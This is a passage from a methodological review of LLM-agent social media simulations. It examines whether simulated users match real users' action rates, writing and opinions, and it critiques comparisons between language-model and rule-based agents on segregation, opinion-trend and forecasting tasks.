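
Everyone who takes a survey gets the same questions, but users of a platform decide for themselves whether to write, repost, react or scroll on, and they differ greatly in how often they do each. On platforms, premise 2 therefore requires simulated users to do each of these things as often as real users do, with the same variation between users, and to write what the people they represent might have written.

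### Who posts, who reposts and who stays silent

*From Who They Are to How They Act* is the most direct test of how agents act. The researchers made seven agents from each of 140 written identities in healthcare, technology, religion and music, 980 agents in all. In each of 25 rounds, Meta's Llama 3 70B chose an action for every agent based on its identity, memories and a feed of posts matched to its interests. In a second version, the prompt also contained a participation style, a short instruction about how to behave on the platform.

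| Action | Identity only | Identity and style |
|---|---|---|
| Write a post | 83.7% | 25.3% |
| Repost | 0.004% | 19.2% |
| Like, dislike or comment | 16.3% | 25.5% |
| Do nothing | 0.006% | 30.0% |

The 980 agents made 24,500 decisions over 25 rounds, so 0.004% amounts to a single repost, which is too few to study how a rumour spreads.

Each of the 140 identities received each of the seven styles once. "Silent Observers" were told to watch without leaving a trace, and "Content Amplifiers" to repost often and post little. The agents mostly followed these instructions. Silent Observers did almost nothing, Content Amplifiers reposted in 77% of their turns, and "Proactive Contributors" wrote posts nearly all the time. Chains of reposts now formed. About 65% ended after one repost, but the longest ran to nine.

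The researchers also sorted the agents with styles into five groups by their mix of actions, then placed each identity-only agent in the group it most resembled. Of the 980 identity-only agents, 904 went into the group that had contained only Proactive Contributors. This method hides smaller differences, because an agent that posts 80% of the time may end up in the same group as one that only posts. But it is very unlikely to have missed a set of habitual reposters, and it found none.

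Personality descriptions did not help much. In a third version, the prompt described each agent as high or low on one of five standard personality traits instead of giving it a style. Agents low in extraversion or high in neuroticism more often did nothing, but the kinds of actions agents took hardly changed, and reposts and reactions stayed close to zero for every personality.

Some of the added variety may come from the agents' record of their own recent actions rather than from the styles. The agents with styles had this record, but the identity-only agents probably didn't, because the researchers equate that version with an earlier platform that lacked one. The styles also worked on Google's Gemma 3 27B. Both models are well behind the current ones, and a stronger model might repost without such instructions.

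### Variety that the modeller wrote

The styles restored variety, but most of it came from the researchers. The mix of actions in the table largely reflects the seven instructions and the decision to give every style the same number of agents. Doubling the number of Silent Observers, for example, would have produced more silence. A rule-based model with user types works the same way, and the researchers drew some of their styles from Murdock and colleagues' classical model, which uses a table of probabilities instead of instructions. Unlike that probability table, the language model also chooses which post to repost and writes the comments.

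*From Who They Are to How They Act* replies that the styles are tendencies, not rules. The language model weighs them against the agent's identity, recent actions and feed, so an agent can depart from its style when the situation warrants it. Its evidence is that the "Occasional Engagers" wrote posts in 0.77% of their turns despite instructions not to.

That is about 27 posts in 3,500 decisions, and a classical agent with a posting probability of 0.0077 would post out of character just as often. Any advantage of the language model would have to come from when its agents post out of character, which the study did not examine. Some of the 27 posts may have occurred because agents had nothing to react to in the first round and could only post or do nothing.

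An agent's reaction rate is harder to adjust with a written instruction than with a number. The instructions limited Occasional Engagers to "minimal reactions", yet these agents liked, disliked or commented in 76% of their turns. To represent someone who reacts to one post in fifty, a modeller would have to keep rewording the instruction and rerunning the simulation until the agent reacted at that rate.

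The researchers then simulated a real community of 1,001 Twitter users, centred on the best-connected account in a dataset about the 2020 American election. A language model wrote each agent's identity from the user's posts. For the styles, the researchers grouped users by how often they posted, reposted, reacted or did nothing. The groups included 423 Occasional Sharers, 279 Silent Observers and 251 Content Amplifiers. Only three users were Proactive Contributors, the type that 92% of the identity-only agents had resembled.

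Content Amplifiers reposted the most and "Interactive Enthusiasts" reacted the most, both in the simulation and in the data. This agreement was close to guaranteed, because users were labelled Content Amplifiers for reposting a lot and the researchers compared the simulation with the same records. It shows that the agents follow their instructions on a realistic network. Testing whether they represent the users would require behaviour that wasn't used to choose the styles, such as what the same people did a month later.

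*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens when such an input is wrong. The researchers simulated 30 days of activity in the technology section of Voat, a Reddit-like site whose users leaned far to the right. They ran the simulation 30 times and compared the results with 30 real periods of the same length. The agents used an uncensored model with 24 billion parameters, and their personas specified age, education, politics, interests and how toxic they should be.

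Rules determined much of what these agents did. At each step, the language model could choose only to do nothing or to take one of two actions that the program had drawn at random with fixed weights. Each agent also had a limit of one to ten actions per turn, drawn from a distribution that gives about three quarters of agents a limit of one.

Several totals in the simulations were close to Voat's. The average simulation had 610 users and 593 threads, compared with 591 and 569 on Voat, though the researchers had set the activity and turnover using other samples from the same forum. But the simulated users differed far too little in how many threads they started. The most active 1% started 5.1% of the threads, while on Voat they typically started 30.4%. In a forum of 600 people, that is roughly the difference between six users who each start a thread about once a week and six who each do so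 almost daily.

The budget probably explains much of this, because no agent could have more than ten times another's budget. In Murdock and colleagues' classical model, the most active users repost thousands of times as often as the least active. Tomašević and colleagues could raise the cap, but the improvement would then come mostly from calibrating a rule rather than from the language model.

The simulated average toxicity score was 0.143, not far above Voat's 0.119, partly because two errors offset each other. Simulated opening posts were almost four times as toxic as real ones (0.116 against 0.031), while simulated comments were less toxic than real comments. Agents with a more toxic persona wrote more toxic text, so this difference between users also came from a setting that the modeller chose.

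### One voice behind many users

Personas influence what agents write more than which buttons they press, but the base model also shapes the writing. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, a classifier identified base models far more reliably than personas, and it still named the right model 90% of the time when the texts came from personas absent from its training data. Each model had characteristic phrases. GLM-4 often wrote that something "resonates deeply", while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b repeatedly mentioned audit trails.

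These habits also affected how other agents responded. The researchers ran 214 small social networks of 20 to 40 agents and rotated the base models among the personas, so that the same persona ran on different models. Posts by the same personas drew an average of 11.5 comments when the personas ran on gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 when they ran on Mistral's Magistral-Small. In networks that mixed four models, the base model explained 32% of the variance in comments per post, and this result held up on data the researchers had kept aside for testing. The persona's share fell from 6% to −7% on that data, which means that using the persona gave worse predictions than guessing the average.

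These shares describe how much attention agents received, which other agents decide. They also depend on which models each network includes. The base model explained 10.2% when each network had only two models. Part of the increase with more models probably occurred because every four-model network contained both the most and the least popular model, while most networks with fewer models lacked at least one of them.

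A more serious limitation for research on human users is that the personas came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Each consisted of an AI agent's name, biography and up to five posts. One described an analyst of the "agent economy" with a passion for visibility strategies. These personas may be more alike than people are, in which case they would explain less of the variation in the agents' behavior. The study therefore can't show how strongly a persona based on a real person would influence an agent.

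The finding about writing style matters even for the usual simulation, where all the users run on the same base model. Differences between models cannot make one user more popular than another in that case, but all the users share the model's verbal habits. Real users pick up phrases from each other, but they learned to write from different sources.

### Passing for human

Researchers often judge simulated users by whether their writing looks human. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to distinguish human replies from replies that nine open models wrote in the name of real users of X, Reddit and Bluesky. Random guessing would be right half the time.

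When the prompt contained a written persona, the classifier correctly told model replies from human ones at least 85% of the time on every model and platform. Leaving out the persona made little difference, and for some models it made the replies slightly harder to detect. Adding ten of the user's own replies to the prompt lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant older posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. After all the adjustments, which included generating 20 replies and keeping the most human-looking one, accuracy was still 70–80%. Emotional tone remained one of the clearest signs that a model had written the reply.

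Models that had not been trained as assistants were the hardest to detect, which fits Kang and colleagues' finding that assistant training narrows the range of replies. Llama with 70 billion parameters was no harder to detect than the version with 8 billion. But most of the models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and all of them are now old, so these detection rates may not hold for current models.

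Fine-tuning gave Pagan and colleagues mixed results, but it clearly helped in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* by Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026). They trained a classifier to distinguish English replies written by humans, a prompted model and a fine-tuned version of the same model. The classifier scored 0.80 out of 1 at recognising the prompted model's replies and 0.64 at recognising the fine-tuned model's.

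People are worse than classifiers at detecting text written by language models. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite every comment in real Reddit threads. They showed 203 participants each real thread next to its rewritten version and asked which was human. Participants chose wrongly 39% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The error rate was 44% for Llama 3 70B and 34% for GPT-4o.

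The artificial commenters differed little from one another. None had a persona, and the same model wrote all the comments in a thread from the same general instructions. Only the position and target length of each comment changed, and Bouleimen and colleagues copied both from the real thread, so humans had supplied part of the variety. Near-identical agents can therefore look human to many readers, although about a fifth of the participants who were best at spotting the artificial threads mentioned that the commenters lacked personality or agreed with each other too much.

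Neither test checks whether a reply resembles the particular user it is supposed to represent, so agents matched to the wrong users would pass as easily as correctly matched ones. Pagan and colleagues' data also suggest that sounding human and sounding like a given person are nearly unrelated. From each set of 20 candidate replies, they picked the one that looked most human and the one closest in meaning to what the user had written. These were the same reply only 5–10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. The set-ups that best evaded the classifier also produced replies that were less similar in meaning to what the users had written. On Bluesky, the typical similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match.

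### Passing for a particular person

Researchers can test whether an agent sounds like a particular person by asking people who know that person. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to build five simulations, all on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Some used a version of the model fine-tuned on the messages, some searched the messages for relevant memories, and some did both. The simulations and the volunteer answered 60 questions, half small talk and half about personal opinions. Judges then ranked the six answers by how likely they were to be the volunteer's.

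Five of the judges were strangers who knew only the volunteer's education, work and demographic details. They preferred answers from one simulation, which used memories without fine-tuning, to the volunteer's own. Seven others had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years, and they ranked the real answers first most often. The friends placed the memory-only approach near the bottom and, among the simulations, preferred those that combined memories with fine-tuning.

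The study covers one volunteer and twelve judges, so the exact rankings may not hold for others. But strangers and friends have a general reason to disagree. Suppose 80% of people with Gina's profile would answer a sad post with sympathy, but Gina always makes a joke. A stranger who knows only her profile should expect sympathy, while her friends will expect a joke. Strangers can therefore judge an agent that always gives the typical reply to be more like Gina than Gina herself.

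A judge who doesn't know a user can only assess whether a reply is plausible for that kind of person, and a reply from the "average persona" is plausible for almost anyone. A population of agents that all write like this persona would therefore do very well with such judges, despite having almost no individual differences.

The friends' judgments also indicate that fine-tuning mostly captured the volunteer's tone, while memories mostly captured opinions. When asked whether big cities or small towns were more appealing, the volunteer chose big cities for the people you meet there. The model with fine-tuning alone matched the volunteer's casual tone, but it said both had their appeal and asked the question back instead of choosing.

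Few users can supply a panel of friends, so other researchers hide a real reply and measure how close a simulated reply comes to it. The English part of *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* includes a comparison with a model given no information about the user. The table shows the average distance in meaning between real replies and those simulated by Llama 3.1 8B, where lower is better.

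| Information about the user | Prompting only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| Biography | 0.513 | 0.407 |
| Past replies | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Both | 0.420 | 0.397 |

Information about the user seems to help a model a great deal when it is only prompted, but much of that help may come from showing the model how people on X write in general. Without examples, the model wrote replies more than four times as long as the real ones, and anyone's past replies would have shown it that people on X are brief. Fine-tuning also taught it this. With no information about the user, the fine-tuned model came as close to the real replies (0.418) as the prompted model did with a biography and up to 29 of the user's past replies (0.420).

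Without user information, the fine-tuned model gives every user the same odds of any reply to a given post. Adding everything known about each user reduced the distance by only 0.021. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because people would not write the same reply twice either. The study did not measure how much, so the model may be closer to the achievable limit than it appears.

Individual examples show why an average distance should be interpreted with some care. When someone complained about a meeting that could have been an email, the real user replied that this was the story of their life. The fine-tuned model, given the user's biography and history, generated a reply telling the person to be grateful for having a job. This reply has the right length and tone for X but expresses the opposite attitude to the real user's.

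The gain from fine-tuning also depends heavily on the data. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) had a small Llama model write replies as very active X users, and scored how many word sequences the real and simulated replies shared. In English, fine-tuning raised the score from 0.019 to 0.239 and brought the sentiment of the replies closer to that of the real ones. In German, the score rose only from 0.005 to 0.021. A simulation that works for American politics may therefore need to be tested again before anyone applies it to German politics.

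All these studies of replies start from a post that the user answered. Münker and colleagues also tried to predict whether a user would answer at all, using a conventional classifier instead of a language-model agent. The classifier was right 98% of the time in English and about 70% in German. However, they assumed that a user had seen and ignored every post the user had not answered, and they tested the classifier on equal numbers of answered and ignored posts.

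Real users ignore most of the posts they see. Suppose someone replies to 10 of every 1,000. A classifier that correctly labels 98% of the posts they answer and 98% of the posts they ignore would predict nearly all of those 10 replies, plus about 20 that never happened. A simulated user that followed these predictions would reply about three times as often as the real one.

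## Rule-based and language-model agents tested on the same task

Language-model agents could have all the faults described so far and still represent people better than rule-based agents do. To find out, researchers have to run both kinds of agent on the same task. The result depends on what they measure the agents against, which in several well-known comparisons is another model's output instead of human behaviour. It also depends on whether both had the same information, and often they did not.

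### Imitating ten classical models

*SocioVerse2* contains the broadest comparison. It replaces the rule in each of ten classical models with a language model. The ten include Schelling's segregation model, Sugarscape, and models of traffic and rumour spreading. Agents in both versions see the same surroundings and choose from the same actions.

The truth in this test was the output of the rules themselves. For each classical model, the researchers chose a few outcomes, such as average wealth, the number of survivors and inequality in Sugarscape, and averaged them over ten runs of the rules. They then scored every run by its distance from those averages:

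consistency = 1 − √(average squared relative error)

If one outcome is 10% too high, another 10% too low and a third exactly right, the score is 1 − √(0.02 ÷ 3) = 0.92. Even the rules score below 1, because chance makes each run differ from the average. Across the ten models, the rules scored 0.911, DeepSeek-V3 0.900, GPT-4o 0.898 and Qwen3-235B 0.885.

The language models therefore imitated the rules almost as closely as separate runs of the rules resemble one another. This is not evidence that they imitate people, and agents that behaved more like people than the rules do would have scored lower. Schelling's model provides a possible example. When the prompt contained only the numbers that the rule uses, every resident was satisfied by step 12, as under the rule. When the prompt described the neighbourhood in words and mentioned patience and the cost of moving, this took until step 18.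 The slower pace may be more realistic, since real households also move reluctantly, but the benchmark had no household data to test this.

Some of the scores are also easier to achieve than they look because they include quantities that the agents' decisions can't change. The score for Schelling's model combines the number of residents satisfied at the end with the number satisfied in the initial random layout, and the score for the rumour model combines the number of agents who hear the rumour with the size of the connected network.

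The scoring also favours language models whose results vary less between runs than those of the rules. Suppose the rules for an opinion model produce two clusters of opinion in half of the runs and four in the other half, for an average of three. A language model that produced three clusters every time would get a perfect score for an outcome that never occurs under the rules. In the tests, all three language models matched or beat the rules' own score on the opinion model. They did worst, relative to the rules, in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament that required them to follow fixed strategies exactly.

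*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) made a much smaller change to Schelling's model. Only one of about 320 agents used a language model, and only to count its similar and different neighbours. Each neighbour introduced itself with "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful", and the agent was assigned a preference for blue or red. The ordinary rule then decided whether the agent moved. The smallest of four Qwen3.5 models misjudged the sentence about the sky every time, and the next smallest got stuck when it had to count three neighbours at once. With a model that passed these checks, the share of satisfied agents followed the same course as in the fully rule-based version. The 20 simulations took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for the rule-based version.

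The agreement was almost inevitable because one agent in 320 directly accounts for only 0.3 percentage points of the share of satisfied agents, and the researchers allowed a difference of up to 5 points either way. Even an agent that miscounted every time would probably have produced the same result.

### Two opinion models and no record of real opinions

Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, compared language-model agents with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a classical opinion model in which people are partly open to influence and partly attached to their starting point:

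new opinion = *s* × average opinion of neighbours + (1 − *s*) × own initial opinion

The number *s* is the person's susceptibility. If *s* is 0.4, a person who starts at 1 and whose neighbours average 0 moves to 0.6 and stays there unless the neighbours' average changes.

The researchers simulated 100 users for 21 days, drawing their party leanings and activity from Twitter data on the 2022 Italian election. The agents discussed four topics, including immigration and nuclear energy. At the end of each day, the language model updated the opinions of the agents that had been active. The researchers ran the Friedkin-Johnsen model in parallel, using the network of followers that the language-model agents had built.

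Average opinions usually moved in the same direction in both versions, mostly towards neutral. They tended to jump in the language-model version and change gradually in the classical one. On civil rights, the typical member of one coalition moved to full approval in the language-model version, while the other three coalitions did not move. In the classical version, three coalitions drifted towards neutral. Composta and colleagues had no record of how the real users' opinions changed, so there is no way to tell which version was closer.

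However, coalitions that started with the same opinion on a topic followed exactly the same path in the language-model version, which bears on premise 2. The personas named each agent's coalition and described its principles, but this apparently made no difference to how the typical member's opinion changed. A rule that used only the starting opinion would also have given these coalitions identical paths.

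Composta and colleagues had real data on who replied to whom and how toxic the replies were. About 91% of the correlations between simulated and real replies within coalitions were not statistically significant, and neither were 97–98% of the correlations for toxicity. The within-coalition tests had little chance of reaching significance, because each used only four data points, one per coalition, and a correlation across four points has to exceed 0.95 to be significant. The Friedkin-Johnsen model doesn't generate replies, so this test could not include it.

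### Restoring segregation in Chicago

*SocioVerse2* also compares both kinds of agent with the real city of Chicago, using the dissimilarity index. This is the share of one group that would have to move to another neighbourhood for two groups to be spread in the same proportions. In the 2010 census, the index for Black and White residents across Chicago's 781 census tracts was 0.835.

The researchers started from the census pattern, moved a random 15% of households, and checked whether the simulated households would restore the pattern in 15 steps. The city had 19,235 agents, each representing about 138 residents and belonging to one of 241 archetypes that combined race, income, family type and neighbourhood type. The researchers queried DeepSeek-V3 once per archetype in each tract, a method similar to the one in Chopra and colleagues' simulation of New York.

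| Dissimilarity index | Black–White | Hispanic–White | Asian–White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 census | 0.835 | 0.608 | 0.434 |
| After the random moves | 0.716 | 0.500 | 0.423 |
| Language model, step 15 | 0.782 | 0.577 | 0.435 |

The language model closed 55% of the gap on the Black–White index and 71% on the Hispanic–White index. Several rules came closer on the Black–White index. A utility rule, which scores each tract on its racial mix, housing cost, safety and other features, reached 0.839. Even Schelling's simple rule, which gives every household the same threshold, reached 0.788 when unhappy households moved to the best neighbouring tract.

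The utility rule made Asian and White residents more segregated than they really were. A rule with a separate threshold for each group did the same, and also overshot the Black–White index at 0.875. Only the language model moved both of the larger indices well towards the census without overshooting the Asian–White one. That is an advantage for anyone studying several groups at once, but the Asian–White index was never far off, since leaving every displaced household where it was would have missed the census value by only 0.011.

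The rules used the same map as the language model, and the two more elaborate ones also used the same archetype parameters. But the language-model version also relied on hand-set limits to prevent too much sorting: a ceiling on own-race share, a budget of moves for each race, and a cap on arrivals in each tract. The rules shared the move budget and the cap on arrivals, but the paper does not say they shared the own-race ceiling. If that ceiling applied only to the language model, it would help explain why only the language model avoided overshooting. When the researchers removed the mobility limits in a 218-tract part of the city, the language-model households overshot the census too. The researchers conclude that these limits determined where the sorting stopped.

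The households' preferences also came largely from the modellers. The researchers gave every archetype an ideal percentage of neighbours from its own group and weights for seven factors, which they had taken from nine published studies. *SocioVerse2* nevertheless says that documented differences in racial preference arose without any hand-coded preference rule. When the researchers hid race from the prompt, the Black–White index fell by 0.033 instead of rising by 0.110. The language model, much like the utility rule, was applying preferences that sociologists had already measured in people.

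A citywide index can also improve while individual neighbourhoods become less accurate. At the end of the simulation, the tract-by-tract match between simulated and real racial shares had an R² of 0.79, where 1 is perfect. A rough calculation suggests that the match was better before the agents made any decisions. If the displaced households were spread evenly over the city, each tract's racial mix would have shifted 15% of the way towards the city average. The Black–White index would then have fallen from 0.835 to 0.85 × 0.835 = 0.71, close to the reported 0.716, and R² would have been about 1 − 0.15² = 0.98. The simulated households may therefore have rebuilt segregation partly in the wrong places.

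### How 300 users steer 700

The best-known comparison with real opinion trends is *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change* (Mou, Wei and Huang, 2024), which simulated 1,000 real Twitter users for each of three movements: MeToo, the protests over the end of *Roe v. Wade*, and Black Lives Matter. In each simulation, GPT-3.5 played 300 core users, chosen for their influence and activity, and the other 700 users followed a classical opinion rule.

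Each simulation had 14 steps. At every step, each core user's agent read its persona, memories, feed and the news, and then acted, for example by writing a post. Software scored any message it wrote from −1 (strongly against the movement) to 1 (strongly for it). Each core user also had a double in the rule-based model, and the program replaced the double's attitude with that score. Ordinary users then reacted to the doubles as they would to each other.

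Under one bounded-confidence rule on MeToo, for example, an ordinary user moves 10% of the way towards a core user's attitude if it is within 0.3 of their own. Influence runs only from core users to ordinary users. Core users also affect the overall average directly, because they make up 30% of the population. If their attitudes all rise by 0.1, the average rises by 0.03 even if no ordinary user reacts.

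Mou and colleagues tried five rules for the ordinary users and compared each hybrid with a population in which all 1,000 users followed the same rule. They measured both against the average attitude in the real users' tweets over time. The table shows the best correlation with that average for each movement.

| Movement | Rules only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MeToo | 0.483 | 0.724 |
| *Roe v. Wade* | 0.733 | 0.758 |
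| Black Lives Matter | 0.448 | 0.605 |

The hybrid had the higher correlation in all 15 pairings of a rule with a movement. It helped most where the rule alone got the direction wrong. For example, the correlation for one bounded-confidence rule rose from −0.776 to 0.361 on *Roe*. The spread of attitudes was also slightly closer to the real spread in 13 of the 15 pairings, but the average attitude was further from the real one in 8 of the 15. The researchers attribute this to the language model's tendency to produce clear stances, which made the population look more supportive than it was.

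Fourteen steps are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. Even if the steps were independent, which they are not, the 95% confidence interval around 0.724 would run from about 0.31 to 0.91, which includes the 0.483 for the rules. The fifteen wins out of fifteen are closer to three out of three as evidence, because the pairings are not independent either. Ordinary users cannot influence core users, so one set of core messages can serve all five rules, and according to an appendix, the researchers generated the messages once and reused them.

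The language model's temperature also affected the results. Raising it from 0 to 1 lowered the correlation of one MeToo hybrid from 0.704 to 0.436, below that of its rule alone, but raised that of the best *Roe* hybrid to 0.877. The hybrids still won 14 of the 15 pairings.

### Only one side read the news

Mou and colleagues gave news only to core users, and the populations that used only rules received none. In the *Roe* simulation, core users learned at the start that the Supreme Court had overturned the ruling, and at step 11 they read about arrests at protests. Agents in the rule-only populations could change their attitudes only in response to one another, so it is not surprising that they missed turns in public opinion caused by outside events.

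A modeller could give the rule-based users the same news by adding one parameter for how far each report shifts attitudes and fitting it on an earlier event. Without that version, the study shows that language-model users who read the news track opinion better than rule-based users who don't, but not how much of the improvement came from the language model.

The rule-based users were also more alike than they needed to be. For each movement, they all shared one set of parameters and differed only in their starting attitudes, whereas the language-model users they were compared with had individual personas.

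The effect of the calibration is harder to judge. The researchers set the parameters by running the rules alone on an earlier event in each movement, then used the same values in the hybrids. This favoured the rules, because nobody tuned the hybrids. But they chose the parameters that best matched the average attitude and its spread, whereas they judged the models mainly on the trend.

### The same answer for everyone

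Mou and colleagues credit the improvement to how accurately the language model reproduced core users' attitudes. They tested this by giving each agent the context that the real user had seen and comparing the agent's response with the user's. On MeToo, the agents' stances matched those of the real users 96.8% of the time. *SocioVerse2* later cited this result as evidence that the agents reproduce the positions of their real counterparts.

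However, nearly all the real responses took the same stance. Of the 2,214 in the MeToo test, 2,166 supported the movement, 33 were neutral and 15 opposed it. An agent that always answered "support" would have been right 97.8% of the time, slightly more often than the language model.

The paper also reports an F1 score, which is more informative when one answer dominates. For a single stance it is

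F1 = 2 × correct predictions ÷ (times predicted + times it occurs)

An agent that always answers "support" has an F1 score of 2 × 2,166 ÷ (2,214 + 2,166) = 0.989 for support and 0 for each of the other two stances. Its average over the three is 0.330, compared with 0.340 for the language model. The paper says that it averages F1 equally over classes for two other tests but doesn't say so for stance. It must have done the same there, because a score weighted by class size would be above 0.9 for agents that are right 97% of the time.

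| | Accuracy: agents | Accuracy: always "support" | F1: agents | F1: always "support" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeToo | 0.968 | 0.978 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| *Roe v. Wade* | 0.943 | 0.981 | 0.336 | 0.330 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.899 | 0.962 | 0.374 | 0.327 |

On MeToo, the agents' F1 scores for the three stances average 0.340, so they sum to 1.02. Support accounts for about 0.98 of that, which leaves 0.04 for neutral and opposed together. The agents almost never identified who would depart from the majority, but they had few chances to do so because only 15 of the 2,214 responses were opposed. The test is therefore weak evidence about individual differences either way.

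The agents also had to choose between writing a post and reposting. They chose correctly in 73%, 67% and 78% of cases for the three movements, while always predicting a repost would have been correct in 81%, 94% and 91%. However, their averaged F1 score was higher than that of always predicting a repost on MeToo (0.52 compared with 0.45) and Black Lives Matter (0.58 compared with 0.48), though slightly lower on *Roe*. The personas therefore contained some information about who writes original posts.

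The hybrids' better trends are much more likely to have come from how strongly the agents expressed their support after each piece of news than from distinguishing supporters from opponents. A population of identical supporters might have reacted in much the same way.

### Other ways to divide the work

In Mou and colleagues' hybrid, the same 300 people run on a language model from beginning to end. *GASim* chooses again at every step. It gives the language model to the agents whose neighbours disagree most, using a measure called entropy:

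entropy = −sum over opinions of (share × log₂ share)

An agent's entropy is 0 if its four neighbours all hold the same opinion, and 1 if they are split evenly between two opinions. The idea is that opinion leaders emerge where people meet different views, and may not be the users with the most followers. However, the same user can run on a language model at one step and on numerical rules at the next, which makes it harder to give that user a stable character.

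*GASim* replaces the hand-written rule for ordinary users with a neural network trained on opinion data. The network's inputs include the text of each user's profile, so two users with the same opinions and neighbours can still react differently. It also updates all users at once. The researchers estimate that updating a million rule-based users one after another for 30 steps would take over 100 hours. The whole system ran 9.94 times as fast as the earlier kind of hybrid and used less than a fifth of the tokens. The researchers also report that it matched the shape of real opinion trends more closely. Both systems are hybrids, so the comparison does not show whether either is better than rules alone.

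*POSIM* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for part of each simulated user's behavior. The model updates the user's beliefs, selects a motive such as venting or curiosity, and writes the post. The paper simulates three controversies on the Chinese platform Weibo, about a public figure's luxury earrings, a harassment case at a university library and a restaurant chain's prepared food. Each simulation had between 1,530 and 1,987 users and advanced in ten-minute steps.

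Classical equations decide when users act. The program uses a Hawkes process, in which every event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

activity rate = background rate + sum over past events of *α* × exp(−*β* × time since the event)

*α* sets the size of the boost and *β* sets how fast it fades. With a *β* of 0.5 per hour, the boost halves in about 1.4 hours. Outside news, which the researchers schedule in advance, gets a larger and longer-lasting boost than users' own posts. Another equation moves each user's emotions a fixed fraction of the way towards those of their neighbours, as in many classical opinion models.

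Zhang and colleagues report that the simulation closely matched the real events on measures of behaviour, content and network structure. Some of that match comes from the rules. If activity surges after an official statement, the Hawkes process produces the surge regardless of what the language model writes. Measures of the posts' wording and sentiment are better evidence about the language model, because the equations don't generate text. Keeping the timing equations and replacing only the language model's decisions with rules would show what the model adds on the other measures.

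### Predicting real users and firms

Language-model agents most clearly outperformed classical models in *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers copied two real Twitter networks, one from discussions of COVID-19 and one from the 2020 American election, and created one agent per user, all running on the small model Mistral-7B. They then compared the agents' opinions with each user's later opinion, which they measured from the sentiment of the user's tweets on a scale from −1 to 1. The agents' average error was 0.150 on COVID-19 and 0.121 on the election, in both cases less than half that of the best classical model.

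This is better evidence than a matching trend, because it compares each agent with its own user. But the agents had much more information than the classical models, which calculate with opinions as numbers. Each agent had a persona, emotional characteristics, a level of stubbornness, a position in the network and a memory of past exchanges. When Berjawi and colleagues removed these parts one at a time, they found that the agents' attributes contributed most. The gain may therefore come as much from the extra information about each user as from the language model. A regression that predicted each user's next opinion from the same attributes would help separate these two effects. Sentiment is also an imperfect measure of opinion, since an angry tweet in defence of vaccines can score as negative.

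The differences are smaller when the agents represent firms. *SocioVerse2* cites a simulation of bidding for Chinese public drug contracts, whose results were compared with the firms that had actually won. Language-model bidders matched the actual winners 66% of the time and rule-based bidders 64%. Bidders with strategies learned by trial and error in the simulation did best, at 75%.

Another study in *SocioVerse2* simulated 300 manufacturers to estimate the American purchasing managers' index, a monthly survey in which a figure above 50 means industry is growing. The study compared this simulation with a "mechanical-threshold twin", apparently the same simulation with fixed cut-offs in place of the language model's judgement.

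| Average error, in index points | January 2022 – October 2023 | November 2023 – June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model firms | 1.025 | 0.892 |
| Mechanical twin | 1.041 | 0.940 |
| Repeating last month's figure | 1.073 | 0.894 |

The language-model firms had slightly smaller errors than the twin in both periods. In the second, which began after the language model's training data ended, they did no better than repeating last month's figure. The twin was more often right about whether the index would rise or fall: 70% of the time versus 65% in the first period, and 66% versus 59% in the second.

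### What a fair test would keep equal

A few changes to Mou and colleagues' study would make it a fair test. The researchers would give the rule-based users the news as a number and estimate each user's parameters from the same past tweets that supply the language model's personas. They would calibrate both versions on the first event of each movement, using the same measure of success, and choose the best rule before looking at the second event. They would also generate the language-model messages several times to measure how much the result depends on chance.

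The test would also need a different sample of users. A sample in which 98% of the responses support the movement cannot show whether agents reproduce individual differences. The new sample would need enough opponents and undecided users for mistakes about them to affect the score, and the results would include the score from predicting the same answer for every user.

Even then, a better result for the hybrid would not show that the personas were responsible. Two control runs would help to test this. In the first, all 300 core users would share the persona of a typical supporter. If the correlation stayed near 0.724, the gain would have come from a language model reading the news and not from differences between users. In the second, the 300 personas would be shuffled among the core users' places in the network. If the correlation did not fall, matching each persona to the right person would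 have added nothing to the forecast. Mou and colleagues estimate that simulating one event costs 20 to 30 dollars, so running each control once for all three movements would have cost less than 200 dollars.

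## Whether realistic individuals make a simulation more informative

According to premise 3, a simulation supports better conclusions when its individuals differ as real ones do. Whether that is true depends on what the researchers want to conclude. A forecast only has to get the total right, however the model arrives at it. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) gives the example of a barometer, which helps predict the weather but does not produce it. Forecasters can therefore ignore individual differences unless including them improves the forecast. For example, Mou and colleagues' hybrids followed opinion trends fairly well even though their agents almost never identified dissenters.

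A simulation meant to explain a phenomenon needs to include only the individual differences that are part of the proposed mechanism. To test an intervention, agents must respond as people would to something that hasn't happened yet, so matching people's current behaviour isn't enough. For training or illustration, a few convincing characters may be enough, even if their proportions don't match those in the real population.

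Errors in a simulation used for illustration can even be useful. Zhao and colleagues describe a year-long project in which a university's emergency planners helped design simulations with language-model agents. The planners doubted the predictions, even when the agents behaved believably. But noticing errors in a simulation reminded them of things they knew and had not mentioned, such as the need for wheelchair ramps in an evacuation.

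### One sales curve from two populations

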